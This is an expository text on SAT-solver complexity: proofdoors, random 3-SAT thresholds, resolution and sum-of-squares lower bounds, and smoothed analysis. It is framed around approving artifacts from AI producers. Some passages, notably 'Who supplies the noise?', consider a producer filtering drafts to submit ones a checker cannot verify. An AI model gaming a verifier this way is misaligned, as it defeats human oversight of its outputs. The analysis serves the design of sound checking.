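Logicians call such a summary an interpolant. In the earlier CDCL example, the clauses (a or b) and (a or not b) can form one chunk, and (not a or c) and (not a or not c) the other. The chunks share only the variable a. The first chunk implies (a), and (a) contradicts the second chunk, so (a) is an interpolant. It is also the clause that the solver learned from its first conflict. After learning it, the solver no longer needs to consider b.

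A proofdoor is a chain of these. The first interpolant follows from the first chunk, each later one follows from the interpolant before it and the next chunk, and the last one contradicts the final chunk. Singh and colleagues proved that such a formula has a resolution refutation of size

O(n · 3^(w+s) · k · c)

where O means "at most a constant multiple of" and the symbols are:

- n, the number of variables in the formula
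- k, the number of chunks
- c, the largest number of clauses in any interpolant
- w, the largest pathwidth of any chunk (for the graph that joins each clause to its variables)
- s, the largest number of clauses from one interpolant needed to derive any clause of the next, which also limits the size of the last interpolant

We derive each clause of an interpolant by assuming it is false and finding a contradiction in the current chunk plus at most s clauses from the previous interpolant. Together these have pathwidth at most w + s, and an unsatisfiable formula of that pathwidth has a refutation of size O(n · 3^(w+s)). The full refutation repeats this derivation for at most c clauses per interpolant and for k chunks.

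Doubling k or c only doubles the bound. Increasing width or dependency raises it much faster, since 3^10 is 59,049 and 3^20 is about 3.5 billion. Singh and colleagues call a proofdoor small if k and c grow at most linearly with n, and w and s at most logarithmically, which makes the bound polynomial in n. For example, if w + s equals the base-2 logarithm of n, the bound is about n^4.6.

The main example is addition of floating-point numbers, which computers store as a fraction and an exponent, as in scientific notation. One circuit computes a + b, another computes b + a, and the formula is satisfiable only if some output bit differs. Each circuit compares the exponents, shifts the smaller number to align it with the larger, adds and rounds. The formula as a whole has large pathwidth, but it has a proofdoor in which w and s are constant and k and c grow in proportion to the number of bits.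 The interpolants encode the fact that the two circuits agree so far. If the incoming carry and the two input bits agree at some position, the sum bit and the outgoing carry agree too, so the refutation can go on to the next position.

The published proof seems to skip the case where the exponents are equal. In that case, the circuit in the paper treats its second input as the larger number, so the two copies select different numbers, but the proof needs those numbers to be equal. This looks easy to repair, since adding the same two numbers in the opposite order gives the same sum and carry at every position. The model also leaves out negative numbers, infinities and other special values.

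Whether a proofdoor is small depends on how the formula is split. One example is the formula for xy = yx, which uses two multiplier circuits for n-bit numbers. Paul Beame and Vincent Liew had earlier found short refutations of it. Singh and colleagues turn these into a small proofdoor by cutting both multipliers into narrow strips and reasoning about the same strip of both at once. If the same formula is instead split so that one whole multiplier comes last and everything else comes before it, some interpolant needs at least 2^n clauses, which is about 1.8 × 10^19 for 64-bit numbers.

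A real solver has to find a good order of work by itself, and the theory guarantees little about that. Singh and colleagues prove that CDCL can refute any formula with small proofdoors in polynomial time, but their idealized solver always guesses correctly. They also prove that deciding whether a formula with a given split has a proofdoor of given dimensions is NP-hard, and they cite a proof that finding a short resolution refutation is NP-hard even when one exists. The theorem therefore describes well how a fast run could go, but we need experiments to tell whether real solvers work that way.

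### A test on hardware designs

Zhang and colleagues made that experiment. It isn't independent, since Vijay Ganesh is an author of both papers.

One study took 766 circuits from a hardware model checking competition and unrolled each for 1 to 100 steps, which gave 76,600 formulas. It used CaDiCaL, a modern CDCL solver, with simplification and deletion of learned clauses switched off. For each circuit, it stopped when the formula became satisfiable or the solver ran out of time, then tested whether a linear, polynomial or exponential curve best fitted the solving times. It repeated the experiment with DPLL, an older method that searches in a similar way but learns no clauses.

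| Solver | Linear | Polynomial | Exponential | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDCL (CaDiCaL) | 333 | 268 | 148 | 17 |
| DPLL | 169 | 272 | 236 | 89 |

Learning helps, but about one circuit in five still gave exponential growth. These growth labels come from fitting curves to at most 100 steps, so they don't establish what happens in the long run. Even so, the variation between circuits is a problem for the older explanations. If small treewidth explained the quick answers, solving time should have grown linearly for every circuit. The linear and exponential groups both had high modularity and similar ratios of clauses to variables. Zhang and colleagues write that hierarchical community structure also fails to separate the groups, but the only community measure they report is ordinary modularity.

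To test proofdoors, they treated each time step as a chunk and computed interpolants in several ways. A solver rarely learns exactly the clauses of a given interpolant, so they checked whether it absorbed the interpolants one after another, in step with the unrolling. A solver has absorbed a clause if, once all but one of the clause's literals are false, the solver can derive the last one or a contradiction without guessing. In the table, iZ3 is a tool that extracts an interpolant from a refutation, and the strongest interpolant contains everything that the earlier chunks imply about the shared variables.

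| Interpolant | Group | Families | In order | Not fully in order | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iZ3 | linear | 242 | 102 | 31 | 109 |
| iZ3 | exponential | 71 | 7 | 11 | 53 |
| strongest | linear | 60 | 41 | 7 | 12 |
| strongest | exponential | 28 | 3 | 1 | 24 |

With iZ3, the pattern expected in the easy, linear families appeared in 77% of the linear families whose analysis finished and in 39% of the exponential ones. The difference is real, but it rests on 18 exponential families. With the strongest interpolants, only four exponential families finished, and three of them showed the same pattern.

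Interpolant size separates the groups better. In many linear families the interpolants stayed below a constant size, while in most of the exponential families tested they grew exponentially. But iZ3 builds its interpolants from a refutation, so a formula that is hard for any reason tends to produce large ones. In reply to a similar worry, Zhang and colleagues say that proofdoor size plausibly drives both the solving time and the time needed to compute the proofdoor. They may be right, but the correlation can't establish this, and computing three interpolants per cut can't rule out a small proofdoor elsewhere.

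Zhang and colleagues also ran a more informative test, in which they scrambled formulas from the linear group by shuffling clauses and literals and swapping a few variables with their negations. Scrambling doesn't remove a small proofdoor, since the same chunks and interpolants still exist, yet solving took 738% longer on average. In the 184 families where they could still compute enough interpolants to see how sizes grew, growth remained linear in 27.7%, became exponential in 27.7%, and fitted neither curve well in the rest. Apparently the solver benefits from the order in which the engineers' tools write the formula. A producer or translation program that wrote the same content in a different order could lose that benefit.

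### What past success is worth

A theorem by Singh and colleagues limits what any explanation of this kind can achieve. It concerns programs that print an endless series of unsatisfiable formulas. No algorithm can decide, for every such program G, whether the formulas have resolution refutations of polynomial size. The proof builds G from an arbitrary program M. To print the t-th formula, G runs M for t steps, then prints a trivial contradiction if M is still running or the pigeonhole formula for t if M has stopped. The formulas therefore have polynomial-size refutations exactly when M never stops, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can always decide whether a program stops.

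The theorem rules out a general test that reads a generator's code and decides whether its formulas will stay easy. Watching the output wouldn't work in general either, because the generator could print a trillion trivial formulas before the first hard one. But the theorem is about arbitrary generators, so it doesn't stop us from finding a property that covers most formulas from chip design.

Real producers are unlikely to behave like G, but we still don't know which habits of human engineers, or of the tools that translate their designs into formulas, the solvers rely on. If it matters most that designs are built from parts within parts, an AI system that writes tangled but correct circuits could defeat a checker that has handled human designs for decades. If the order of clauses matters more, the same system might cause no trouble as long as the translation tool stays the same. Success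 on past instances can't distinguish between these cases, so it is weak evidence about whether instances from a new kind of producer will be easy or hard.

Solving time can be hard to predict even for a single design. For a circuit labeled 6s54, Zhang and colleagues found that solving time grew linearly when the number of steps was even and exponentially when it was odd. The size of the proofdoor followed the same pattern, and they leave the reason to future work. An engineer who had tested this circuit only with even numbers of steps would have seen no sign of the exponential growth.

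## How hard are random unsatisfiable formulas?

Random formulas lack the patterns that engineers and their tools leave in industrial ones, and solvers fail on them at much smaller sizes. In 1997 Bart Selman, Henry Kautz and David McAllester challenged researchers to prove that a hard random formula with 700 variables was unsatisfiable. Olivier Dubois and Gilles Dequen met the challenge in 2001, when CDCL solvers were already solving bounded model checking formulas with tens of thousands of variables.

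Random formulas are also easier to analyze than industrial ones. Theorists have proved that almost all random unsatisfiable formulas require exponentially long resolution proofs, so every CDCL solver needs exponential time on them.

### When does a random formula become unsatisfiable?

The standard model is random 3-SAT. A formula has n variables and rn clauses, where the density r is the number of clauses per variable. Each clause contains three different variables chosen at random, each negated with probability 1/2.

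A clause rules out one of the eight ways to set its three variables. For example, (x or y or not z) is false only if x = 0, y = 0 and z = 1. A given assignment therefore satisfies a random clause with probability 7/8, and all rn clauses with probability (7/8)^(rn). There are 2^n assignments, so the expected number of solutions is

2^n · (7/8)^(rn) = [2 · (7/8)^r]^n

A random 3-SAT formula with n variables and rn clauses has a solution with probability at most [2(7/8)^r]^n. This bound goes to zero as n grows if r is above ln 2 / ln(8/7), or about 5.19. With 1,000 variables and r = 6, the chance of a solution is less than 1 in 10^46.

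The actual change comes at a lower density, near 4.27 in experiments. *Sum of squares lower bounds for refuting any CSP* (Kothari, Mori and colleagues, 2017) cites a proof that almost all large formulas with a density above 4.49 are unsatisfiable. At a density of 4.5, the expected number of solutions for 1,000 variables is still about 10^40, because although most formulas have no solutions, a few have enough to raise the average this high.

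In 1999 Ehud Friedgut proved that the probability that a random 3-SAT formula has a solution drops sharply at some density for each number of variables n, but his theorem allowed that density to change as n grew. *Proof of the satisfiability conjecture for large k* (Ding, Sly and Sun, 2014) shows that the threshold is fixed for clauses with k literals, and lies where statistical physicists had predicted, when k is above some unspecified constant. This does not establish a fixed threshold for 3-SAT.

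Carenini (2026) first improved the bounds on how many clauses the drop can span, then settled the remaining cases by proving that a fixed threshold exists for every k. An internal OpenAI model produced another proof shortly afterwards, and *The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas* (Gamarnik, 2026) rewrites that proof for human readers.

The OpenAI proof relies on the backbone, the set of variables that have the same value in every solution. Suppose f of the n variables are in the backbone and we add a random three-literal clause. The formula becomes unsatisfiable only if all three variables are in the backbone and all three literals are false, which has probability (f/2n)^3. Gamarnik shows that the backbone is small on average over a wide range of clause counts. This limits how much the clause count at which a formula first becomes unsatisfiable varies between formulas. Comparing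 one large formula with two smaller ones then shows that the number of clauses per variable at which this happens converges as n grows.

Neither 2026 proof gives the value of the threshold for 3-SAT, so 4.27 remains an estimate.

### Where do solvers struggle?

In 1991 Peter Cheeseman, Bob Kanefsky and William Taylor proposed that the hardest cases of many NP-complete problems lie near such a threshold. David Mitchell, Bart Selman and Hector Levesque tested this on random 3-SAT in 1992, using the Davis–Putnam procedure. On formulas with 50 variables, the number of steps was low at small densities, peaked at about 4.3 clauses per variable and then fell. About half the formulas at the peak were satisfiable. *The Asymptotic Order of the Random k-SAT Threshold* credits these experiments with much of the model's popularity.

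The pattern is easy to reproduce. K-Dense's *Random 3-SAT Phase Transition Benchmark*, a small study on a company website, ran a newly written solver on 1,120 formulas at 16 densities. The formulas were again hardest to solve where they went from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable. Half were satisfiable at a density of 4.37 with 50 variables and 4.27 with 100. These figures are rough because each setting had only about 35 formulas.

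Formulas are hardest near the threshold because the solver has to search deeply before a wrong guess leads to a contradiction. At low densities there are many solutions, so the solver soon finds one. At high densities a few guesses force many other variables, so contradictions appear early.

But a threshold alone doesn't make a problem hard. Xu and Li point out in *Many Hard Examples in Exact Phase Transitions* that random 2-SAT, with two literals per clause, has a threshold at a density of 1 and is easy at every density. Finding a route that visits every point of a graph once and returns to the start is NP-complete. This problem also has a known threshold on random graphs, yet its random instances are usually easy.

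*On the Empirical Time Complexity of Random 3-SAT at the Phase Transition* (Mu and Hoos, 2015) measures how the running time of six solvers grows with formula size near the threshold. Three are local search solvers, which start with a complete assignment and repeatedly flip variables in false clauses. The other three are complete solvers based on DPLL, so they can also refute formulas.

The median time of the local search solvers grew polynomially, while that of the complete solvers grew exponentially. Mu and Hoos found that the complete solvers' median time grew exponentially even on satisfiable formulas alone. For each of these solvers, the curves for satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas differed mostly by a constant factor.

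If these formulas encoded artifacts, local search would find flaws with far less computation than the complete solvers. But it could never prove that an artifact had no flaws, so it would always time out on a correct one.

Exponential growth also limits the value of better hardware. If solving time doubled with every 20 variables added, a computer a thousand times faster could handle only about 200 more variables. Industrial formulas, by contrast, can be easy to solve even with a million variables.

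### Why can't CDCL be fast on them?

Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved in 1988 that, at any large enough fixed density, almost all random 3-SAT formulas require exponentially long resolution refutations. Since CDCL relies on resolution, better heuristics can't avoid this exponential length, and neither can an AI-written solver that uses only resolution.

A later version of the proof, by Eli Ben-Sasson and Avi Wigderson, shows that the difficulty comes from how little the clauses overlap. In almost every large random formula, any s clauses contain more than 1.5s different variables, as long as s is at most a small fraction of n. This is enough to give each clause a variable of its own, which we can set to make the clause true. So no small group of clauses is contradictory, and a refutation has to use more than cn of the original clauses, for some constant c.

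The score of a clause in the refutation is the smallest number of original clauses that together imply it. Original clauses score 1, and the final contradiction scores more than cn. Resolution combines two clauses into one whose score is at most the sum of theirs. Two clauses that each score below cn/2 therefore can't produce one that scores above cn, so some clause in the refutation must score between cn/2 and cn.

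That clause must be very long. The smallest group of original clauses that implies it contains so many different variables that many of them appear only once. Suppose one of these, x, appears in clause D of the group but not in the derived clause.

Suppose a variable x appears only once in the group, in clause D, and does not appear in the derived clause. The other clauses in the group do not imply the derived clause on their own, so some assignment makes them true and makes both D and the derived clause false. Flipping x makes D true, while the other clauses stay true and the derived clause stays false. This is impossible because the whole group implies the derived clause. Every variable that appears only once in the group must therefore also appear in the derived clause, and the number of such variables is proportional to n.

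The last step is a theorem that a formula with a short refutation also has one without long clauses. If every refutation of a 3-SAT formula contains a clause with at least w literals, then any refutation that rederives a clause each time it uses it has at least 2^(w−3) steps. This bound covers solvers that don't learn clauses, such as DPLL. For CDCL, which reuses learned clauses, the exponent in the bound is proportional to (w − 3)²/n. Since w is proportional to n, both bounds are exponential in n.

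Past the peak, solvers get faster as density increases, and the lower bound from the proof gets weaker. But at any fixed density above the threshold, resolution still takes exponential time, so these formulas are easy only compared with those at the peak.

### What can other methods do?

A formula that is hard for resolution may be easy for another method. For example, Gaussian elimination quickly refutes parity formulas that are hard for CDCL. Random 3-SAT formulas might also be easy for some other method, and they are when they have enough clauses.

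Count a true literal as 1 and a false one as −1. For a clause with literals a, b and c, the expression (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c)/8 is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. Multiplying this out and adding over all m clauses gives

number of false clauses = (m − L + Q − T)/8

Here L is the sum of all the literals, Q is the sum of all products of two literals from the same clause, and T is the sum of all products of three. A satisfying assignment makes the left side zero, so T = m − L + Q. We can therefore refute the formula by showing that no assignment satisfies this equation.

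A program can easily limit the first two sums, L and Q. L is large only if many variables each occur mostly with one sign, which the program can check by counting. For Q, the program puts the pairs of literals into an n-by-n matrix and computes its eigenvalues, which limit how large Q can be for any assignment. When the density is high, L and Q are small compared with m, so a satisfying assignment would need T close to m. This means that almost every clause would have an odd number of true literals.

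T is harder because it contains products of three variables, which don't fit in a table of pairs. However, if two clauses share a variable, we can multiply their products. The shared variable appears twice and its square is 1, so a product of four variables remains. These products fit in an n² by n² table, with one row and one column for each pair of variables. There are roughly m²/n of them, and the eigenvalue bound starts to work when there are about n², which happens when m is about n^1.5.

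Joel Friedman and Andreas Goerdt developed a polynomial-time method that refutes random 3-SAT formulas with about this number of clauses. In 2017, Kothari and colleagues knew of no efficient method for refuting formulas with n^1.49 clauses, not even one that worked only in experiments.

Formulas with fewer clauses can still have short refutations that are hard to find. Uriel Feige, Jeong Han Kim and Eran Ofek showed in 2006 that most random formulas with about n^1.4 clauses have certificates of unsatisfiability that a program can check in polynomial time. These certificates use the same sums.

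If every variable appears an even number of times in a group of clauses, the variables cancel when all the literals are multiplied together. The product is 1 if the number of negations is even and −1 if it is odd. In a group with an odd number of negations, at least one clause has an even number of true literals. A long list of these odd groups with little overlap shows that T must be well below m. Together with the limits on L and Q, this proves that the formula is unsatisfiable.

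*Many Proof Complexity Generators Inside One Demi-Bits Generator* (2026) calls a refutation "existential" when a short certificate exists, as opposed to "efficient" when a polynomial-time algorithm can find one. Here is what this means for 10,000 variables, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors:

| Number of clauses | Clauses per variable | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 42,700 | 4.27 | formulas become unsatisfiable |
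| 400,000 (n^1.4) | 40 | short certificates exist, but no known fast method finds them |
| 1,000,000 (n^1.5) | 100 | a polynomial-time method refutes most formulas |

Between the first two rows, most formulas are unsatisfiable, but nobody knows a general way to certify this with a short proof. The middle row is the most interesting for an approver because a producer that somehow had the certificate could convince a checker that would never have found it alone.

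### Could there be a fast method that nobody has found?

Feige conjectured in 2002 that for every small δ above zero and every large enough constant density, no polynomial-time algorithm can usually certify that every assignment makes at least a fraction δ of a random formula's clauses false. Almost all random formulas at these densities have this property, since even the best assignment leaves close to an eighth of the clauses false when the density is high.

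Researchers use the hypothesis to argue that other problems are hard, including some in machine learning. It is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP because it concerns randomly generated formulas and not just the worst case.

The best evidence for it comes from the sum-of-squares method, a powerful general technique that includes many eigenvalue arguments. It treats the clauses as polynomial equations and looks for a contradiction using the fact that squares are never negative. Its degree, d, is the highest degree of polynomial it may use, and it runs in about n^O(d) time.

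Kothari and colleagues proved that for random 3-SAT with density r, the method fails unless d is at least n/r², up to a logarithmic factor. At a fixed density, d therefore has to grow in proportion to n, and the method takes exponential time. With n^1.4 clauses, d has to be about n^0.2, which is still too large for polynomial time. The bound stops ruling out polynomial time at about n^1.5 clauses, where the known fast methods begin to work.

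The reason is parity. A three-literal clause has four assignments that make an odd number of its literals true: 100, 010, 001 and 111. All four satisfy the clause. Across these four, any two of the literals take each of the combinations 00, 01, 10 and 11 exactly once, just as they would if the values were random. Distinguishing these assignments from random values therefore requires looking at all three literals together. Clauses in a random formula overlap so little that low-degree sum-of-squares proofs can't combine enough of them to reach a contradiction.

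*Many Proof Complexity Generators Inside One Demi-Bits Generator* notes that this is evidence about one method, not a limit on all algorithms. Random XOR constraints also require a sum-of-squares degree proportional to n, yet Gaussian elimination refutes them quickly. A similarly fast method could exist for random 3-SAT. Nobody has found one in decades of work, which is decent evidence, but not proof, that there is none.

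In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an algorithm that would refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Both count the solutions of any 3-SAT formula in 2^o(n) steps, so the exponent grows more slowly than the number of variables, n. If the count is zero, the formula is unsatisfiable. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) describes OpenAI's claim as still under independent review.

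If either result holds, random formulas are easier to refute than some researchers had assumed, since a few papers rely on the assumption that refuting random 4-SAT takes 2^Ω(n) time. Neither result would contradict Feige's hypothesis, because the new algorithms still take far more than polynomial time, or the resolution lower bound, because the algorithms don't work by resolution.

They also make no difference to an approver. Dias and Lima calculate that for random 3-SAT at the threshold, OpenAI's proof guarantees no gain over trying every assignment unless the number of variables has more than 500 billion binary digits. The break-even point for Anthropic's algorithm is lower. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, a preprint written with Anthropic's Claude models, improves the analysis and puts this point at about 2^10,766 clauses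 for the same density, a number with over 3,000 decimal digits.

### Do real artifacts look like this?

Almost every random 3-SAT formula above the threshold is hard for CDCL, and anyone can produce one in a fraction of a second. Hard formulas therefore don't have to be rare or contrived. In the padding example from Hemaspaandra and Williams, by contrast, the hard inputs were a vanishing share of all strings.

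The reduction that proves checking circuits is coNP-hard can easily turn a random formula into an artifact, in this case a circuit. If the formula has 10,000 variables and 60,000 clauses, the circuit is almost certainly correct, since the chance that the formula has a solution is less than 1 in 10^469. A CDCL solver could not realistically prove the circuit correct. But nobody would want this circuit, because a wire fixed at 0 does the same job.

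Zdeborová (2008), in *Statistical Physics of Hard Optimization Problems*, writes that people regard random problems either as extremely hard, because they have no obvious structure to exploit, or as extremely simple, because probability theory describes them well. Both views apply to this circuit, since we can be almost certain that it is correct and still be unable to prove it.

That confidence depends entirely on knowing how the producer made the formula. The calculation above would not apply if the producer chose an assignment first and kept only clauses that the assignment satisfies, or started from a different hard problem such as factoring. Near the threshold, even a formula that really was generated at random could easily be either satisfiable or unsatisfiable. In *Predicting Satisfiability at the Phase Transition*, Xu, Hoos and Leyton-Brown used features that are quick to compute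 to tell the two apart with about 70% accuracy. This is well above chance, but an approver who relied on such predictions would make many false approvals.

Designed artifacts differ from random formulas in ways that matter to the lower bounds. The resolution proof requires every small group of clauses to spread over many variables. Clauses that describe an adder don't do this, because those for one bit position mostly involve the same few wires. The argument also fails for the hierarchical formulas of Li and colleagues, which contain no large expanders. (A designed formula with a little random noise is a case in between.)

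A correct adder is also correct for a reason its designer could explain, such as that each carry depends only on the bits below it. That explanation often outlines a short proof. A random formula is unsatisfiable only because it has too many clauses for any assignment to satisfy, and at these densities nobody knows how to turn that into a short proof. The theorems about random formulas are therefore a poor guide to designed artifacts. They could be a better guide to artifacts that a producer found by trial and error, without any such explanation.

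## Does slight random noise make hard instances easy?

If hard instances depend on delicate coincidences, a small random change should usually remove the difficulty, and a checker that fails on the original instance might do well on most slightly changed versions of it. Smoothed analysis makes this idea precise. An adversary chooses the worst possible input, random noise alters it slightly, and we measure the algorithm's average running time on the result.

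Spielman and Teng (2008), in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, define the smoothed complexity of an algorithm on inputs of size n as

max over x of E[ C(x + σ‖x‖g) ]

Here x is the adversary's input, a list of numbers, and C is the algorithm's cost. The noise g is a list of independent random numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The factor ‖x‖ scales the noise to the size of the input, such as its largest entry, and σ sets the noise level. E averages over the noise alone. If σ is 0, the formula gives the worst-case cost. If σ is very large, the noise outweighs the input and the formula gives the average cost on purely random inputs. An algorithm has polynomial smoothed complexity if the formula's value is at most a polynomial in n and 1/σ.

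### Why the simplex method is fast

Spielman and Teng wanted to explain the simplex method, which solves linear programs. A linear program is the problem of finding the largest value of a linear expression under linear inequalities, such as a factory's greatest profit given its limits on steel and labor. The inequalities enclose a many-sided solid, and the best value occurs at a corner. The simplex method moves from corner to corner along the edges, improving the value until no neighboring corner is better.

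In practice, the number of steps grows roughly in proportion to the size of the program. But in 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty built programs that make it grow exponentially. One version is a slightly squashed cube, in which x1 lies between 0 and 1 and each later variable satisfies

x(j−1)/4 ≤ x(j) ≤ 1 − x(j−1)/4

A cube in 50 variables is defined by only 100 inequalities but has about 10^15 corners. Under some rules for choosing the next corner, the method passes through an exponential number of them.

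Spielman and Teng proved that, whatever program the adversary chooses, adding independent bell-curve noise to every number in the inequalities makes the expected number of steps polynomial. The version of the method in their proof projects the solid onto a plane and follows the outline of its shadow. A worst-case solid can cast a shadow with exponentially many corners, but only if the corners are extremely close together. Noise makes this unlikely, so a typical step covers a non-negligible part of the outline.

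The original bound for d variables and n inequalities was about n^86 · d^55 · σ^(−30). *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method* (Bach and Huiberts, 2025) reduces it to about σ^(−1/2) · d^(11/4) · log(n)^(7/4), plus a term that doesn't depend on σ. Cutting the noise σ by a factor of 100 multiplies the old bound by 10^60 and the new one by at most 10. The paper also proves that no simplex method can depend less on σ, apart from logarithmic factors.

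Spielman and Teng argue that the theorem applies in practice because most real data are noisy. If a factory has only estimated how much steel each product needs, its figures are already off by small random amounts, so it would have to be unlucky to end up with one of the bad programs.

Bach, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Smoothed Analysis*, doubt that this explains the method's success. In most real linear programs, over 99.9% of the entries are zero, and the theorem's noise makes all of them nonzero. If we add noise only to the nonzero entries, the squashed cube still takes exponentially many steps under Bland's rule, a well-known way of choosing the next corner. Real entries can also depend on each other in ways that independent noise destroys. In the test problem PILOT4, independent changes of 0.1% to the coefficients of one constraint make the original solution miss the required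 value by 150% on average. The smoothed bounds also improve as the noise grows, yet software makers advise users to enter their numbers as precisely as possible.

These objections weaken the theorem as an explanation of the simplex method's speed in practice, but they don't refute it. The simplex method is also a limited guide to verification, because smoothed analysis explained why one method does well on a problem already known to be easy. Other algorithms solve every linear program in polynomial time, whereas no polynomial-time algorithm is known for any coNP-hard problem.

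### Noise in a formula

A propositional formula contains no numbers to perturb, so Uriel Feige proposed a different kind of noise in 2007. An adversary chooses the formula, and the noise then negates each literal independently with a small probability ε. With ε = 0.01, the clause (x or y or not z) stays the same 97% of the time and otherwise becomes something like (x or not y or not z). The noise never changes which variables appear together in a clause.

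With enough clauses, the noise almost always makes the formula unsatisfiable. To make a true clause false, the noise has to flip all its true literals (at most three) and leave the others unchanged. Any given assignment therefore makes any given clause false with probability at least ε³. Counting expected solutions, as for random formulas, then shows that almost no large formula has a solution once there are more than about 0.69/ε³ clauses per variable. It remains to prove that such a formula is unsatisfiable.

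Feige found a polynomial-time method that does this for three-literal clauses when there are about n^1.5 clauses, as many as the known fast methods need for purely random formulas. According to *Smoothed Complexity Theory* (2012), the number of clauses per variable must be at least proportional to √(n log log n)/ε². For 10,000 variables and ε = 0.01, that is roughly a million clauses per variable, ignoring the constant and the double logarithm.

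*Algorithms and Certificates for Boolean CSP Refutation* (Guruswami, Kothari and Manohar, 2021) gives a method for strong refutation, which means proving that every assignment leaves at least some fixed fraction of the clauses false. Feige's method proves only that no assignment satisfies every clause. The newer method also works for clauses with any number k of literals, given about n^(k/2) clauses, which again matches the random case.

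Their method takes longer when there are fewer clauses. For three-literal clauses and any δ between 0 and 1, it takes about 2^(n^δ) steps when there are about n^(1.5 − δ/2) clauses. For example, it takes about 2^(n^0.2) steps with n^1.4 clauses. As the number of clauses falls toward a fixed multiple of n, the time approaches 2^n.

It may seem surprising that such slight noise is enough. But flipping a literal with probability 0.01 has the same effect as selecting it with probability 0.02 and then setting its sign by a coin toss. About eight clauses in a million therefore end up with three completely random signs. A refutation of those clauses alone refutes the whole formula, so it is enough if there are sufficiently many of them. (In a formula with a million clauses there would be only eight, so this argument needs very large formulas.)

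The difficulty is that the adversary still chooses which variables those clauses contain. The previous section described groups of clauses in which every variable appears an even number of times, so that the variables cancel. Feige conjectured in 2008 that every large enough collection of clauses contains small groups of this kind, however the variables are chosen. Guruswami and colleagues proved the conjecture, which implies that smoothed formulas with about n^1.4 clauses have short certificates of unsatisfiability, as random ones do.

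"Algorithms and Certificates for Boolean CSP Refutation: Smoothed is no harder than Random" interprets its results as suggesting that worst-case hardness comes from "islands of pathology", and that the pattern of negations causes the trouble rather than the choice of variables. This is a fair reading for dense formulas. But being no harder than random still allows smoothed formulas to be very hard when they are sparse, because sparse random formulas are very hard. If the adversary starts with a random formula that has six clauses per variable, randomly flipping its signs produces another random formula, and CDCL still needs exponential time. If Feige's 2002 hypothesis is right, no polynomial-time method can usually give strong refutations at large constant densities either.

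Formulas from real artifacts are sparse. A checker usually encodes a circuit with one variable per wire and three or four clauses per gate, so the formula has only three or four clauses per variable, however large the circuit is.

The noise also changes the question. These three clauses describe an AND gate with inputs a and b and output c:

(a or not c), (b or not c), (not a or not b or c)

Suppose the noise turns the first clause into (a or c). If a = 0 and b = 1, the output now has to be 1 instead of 0. If a and b are both 0, no value of c satisfies all three clauses, so the formula no longer covers that case. An artifact whose only flaw occurs when both wires are 0 would then yield an unsatisfiable formula, and an approver who relied on the refutation would wrongly approve the artifact.

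### When the adversary moves last

In smoothed analysis, an adversary chooses an instance and random noise then perturbs it. *Beyond Worst-Case Analysis* (Roughgarden, 2018) contrasts this with other semi-random models, in which a random process generates an instance and an adversary then modifies it.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers asked about a version of this reversed order on MathOverflow. Suppose a random set of three-literal clauses is just large enough to be almost certainly unsatisfiable, and an adversary chooses which clauses to delete. Gowers asked how hard it can be to decide whether the remaining clauses are satisfiable. In *The converse of smoothed analysis*, Aaronson published Allan Sly's sketch of an answer. By Sly's rough calculation, the problem is NP-hard if the random set has n^(1+ε) clauses, where ε is now any fixed number above zero.

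Sly divides the variables into groups and makes each group behave like a single variable. Within a group, the adversary keeps only clauses that have one or two negated literals. Such a clause is true if the group's variables are all 1 or all 0, but it rules out an eighth of all assignments. With enough of these clauses, only the all-1 and all-0 assignments remain.

The adversary can now write any 3-SAT formula about the groups. To express (A or B or not C), it looks for a random clause that contains one unnegated variable from each of groups A and B and a negated variable from group C. There are so few groups compared with clauses that a suitable clause almost certainly exists for every combination. An adversary that can only delete random clauses can therefore reproduce any hard formula, although it needs many more variables.

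The clauses it keeps no longer form a random formula, as Aaronson agrees in the comments. He adds that it isn't clear whether the construction can work when the number of clauses is only proportional to n.

Several commenters objected to calling this a proof of NP-hardness. An ordinary reduction is one fixed program that works for inputs of every size. Sly's construction is non-uniform, meaning that it also needs extra information for each n, in this case the list of available clauses. No fixed program can compute these lists, because they came from coin tosses. One commenter wrote that the resulting problem doesn't even have a finite description. Another argued that, on one natural definition, the problem is uncomputable with probability 1, so it can't be in NP and therefore can't be NP-complete. A third noted that some starting sets never lead to a hard problem, so the claim can hold only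 for most of them.

The objections are right about the terminology, but they give an approver little reason to worry less. For any given n, the list has only about n^(1+ε) clauses, and an adversary who has the list can quickly pick out the clauses it needs.

Moving last doesn't always help an adversary this much, because the harm it can do depends on what it may change. Roughgarden describes a random graph in which somebody has hidden a clique, a set of points that are all joined to each other. If the clique is large enough, its points have the most connections, and a program can find them by counting. An adversary who may delete only connections outside the clique can easily defeat the counting program, but a more sophisticated method still finds the clique in polynomial time.

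### Who supplies the noise?

An AI system may use plenty of randomness to generate an artifact, but the producer can look at the result before submitting it for approval, and usually no noise is added afterwards. If one draft in a thousand is hard to check, a producer that wants a hard one can write a few thousand drafts and choose. Smoothed bounds are averages over unfiltered noise, so they don't apply to the draft it chooses.

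The approver could move last by adding noise after the submission. But a proof that the noisy version is correct doesn't show that the original is correct, so the approver would have to use the noisy version. This won't work for programs and circuits. An adder with one randomly replaced gate usually adds incorrectly, and a program with a few random changes may not run. The checker might find flaws in the noisy versions very quickly, but only because the noise introduced them.

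Artifacts made of numerical parameters are more promising. Small changes to a neural network's weights often have little effect on its behavior, and the same is true of many settings in control software, although PILOT4 shows that some sets of numbers can't tolerate even a 0.1% change. An approver could add noise to a network's weights, then verify and deploy the noisy network. The producer would have no chance to react to the noise. This would be a good scheme if the noise made verification fast.

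### Networks with noisy weights

Soltanalian (2026) shows in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* that adding slight random noise to a network's parameters can't guarantee that hard instances become easy. The paper studies networks built from ReLU units. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and a constant called a bias, then outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The checker must find an input that pushes the network's output above a threshold, or prove that no such input exists.

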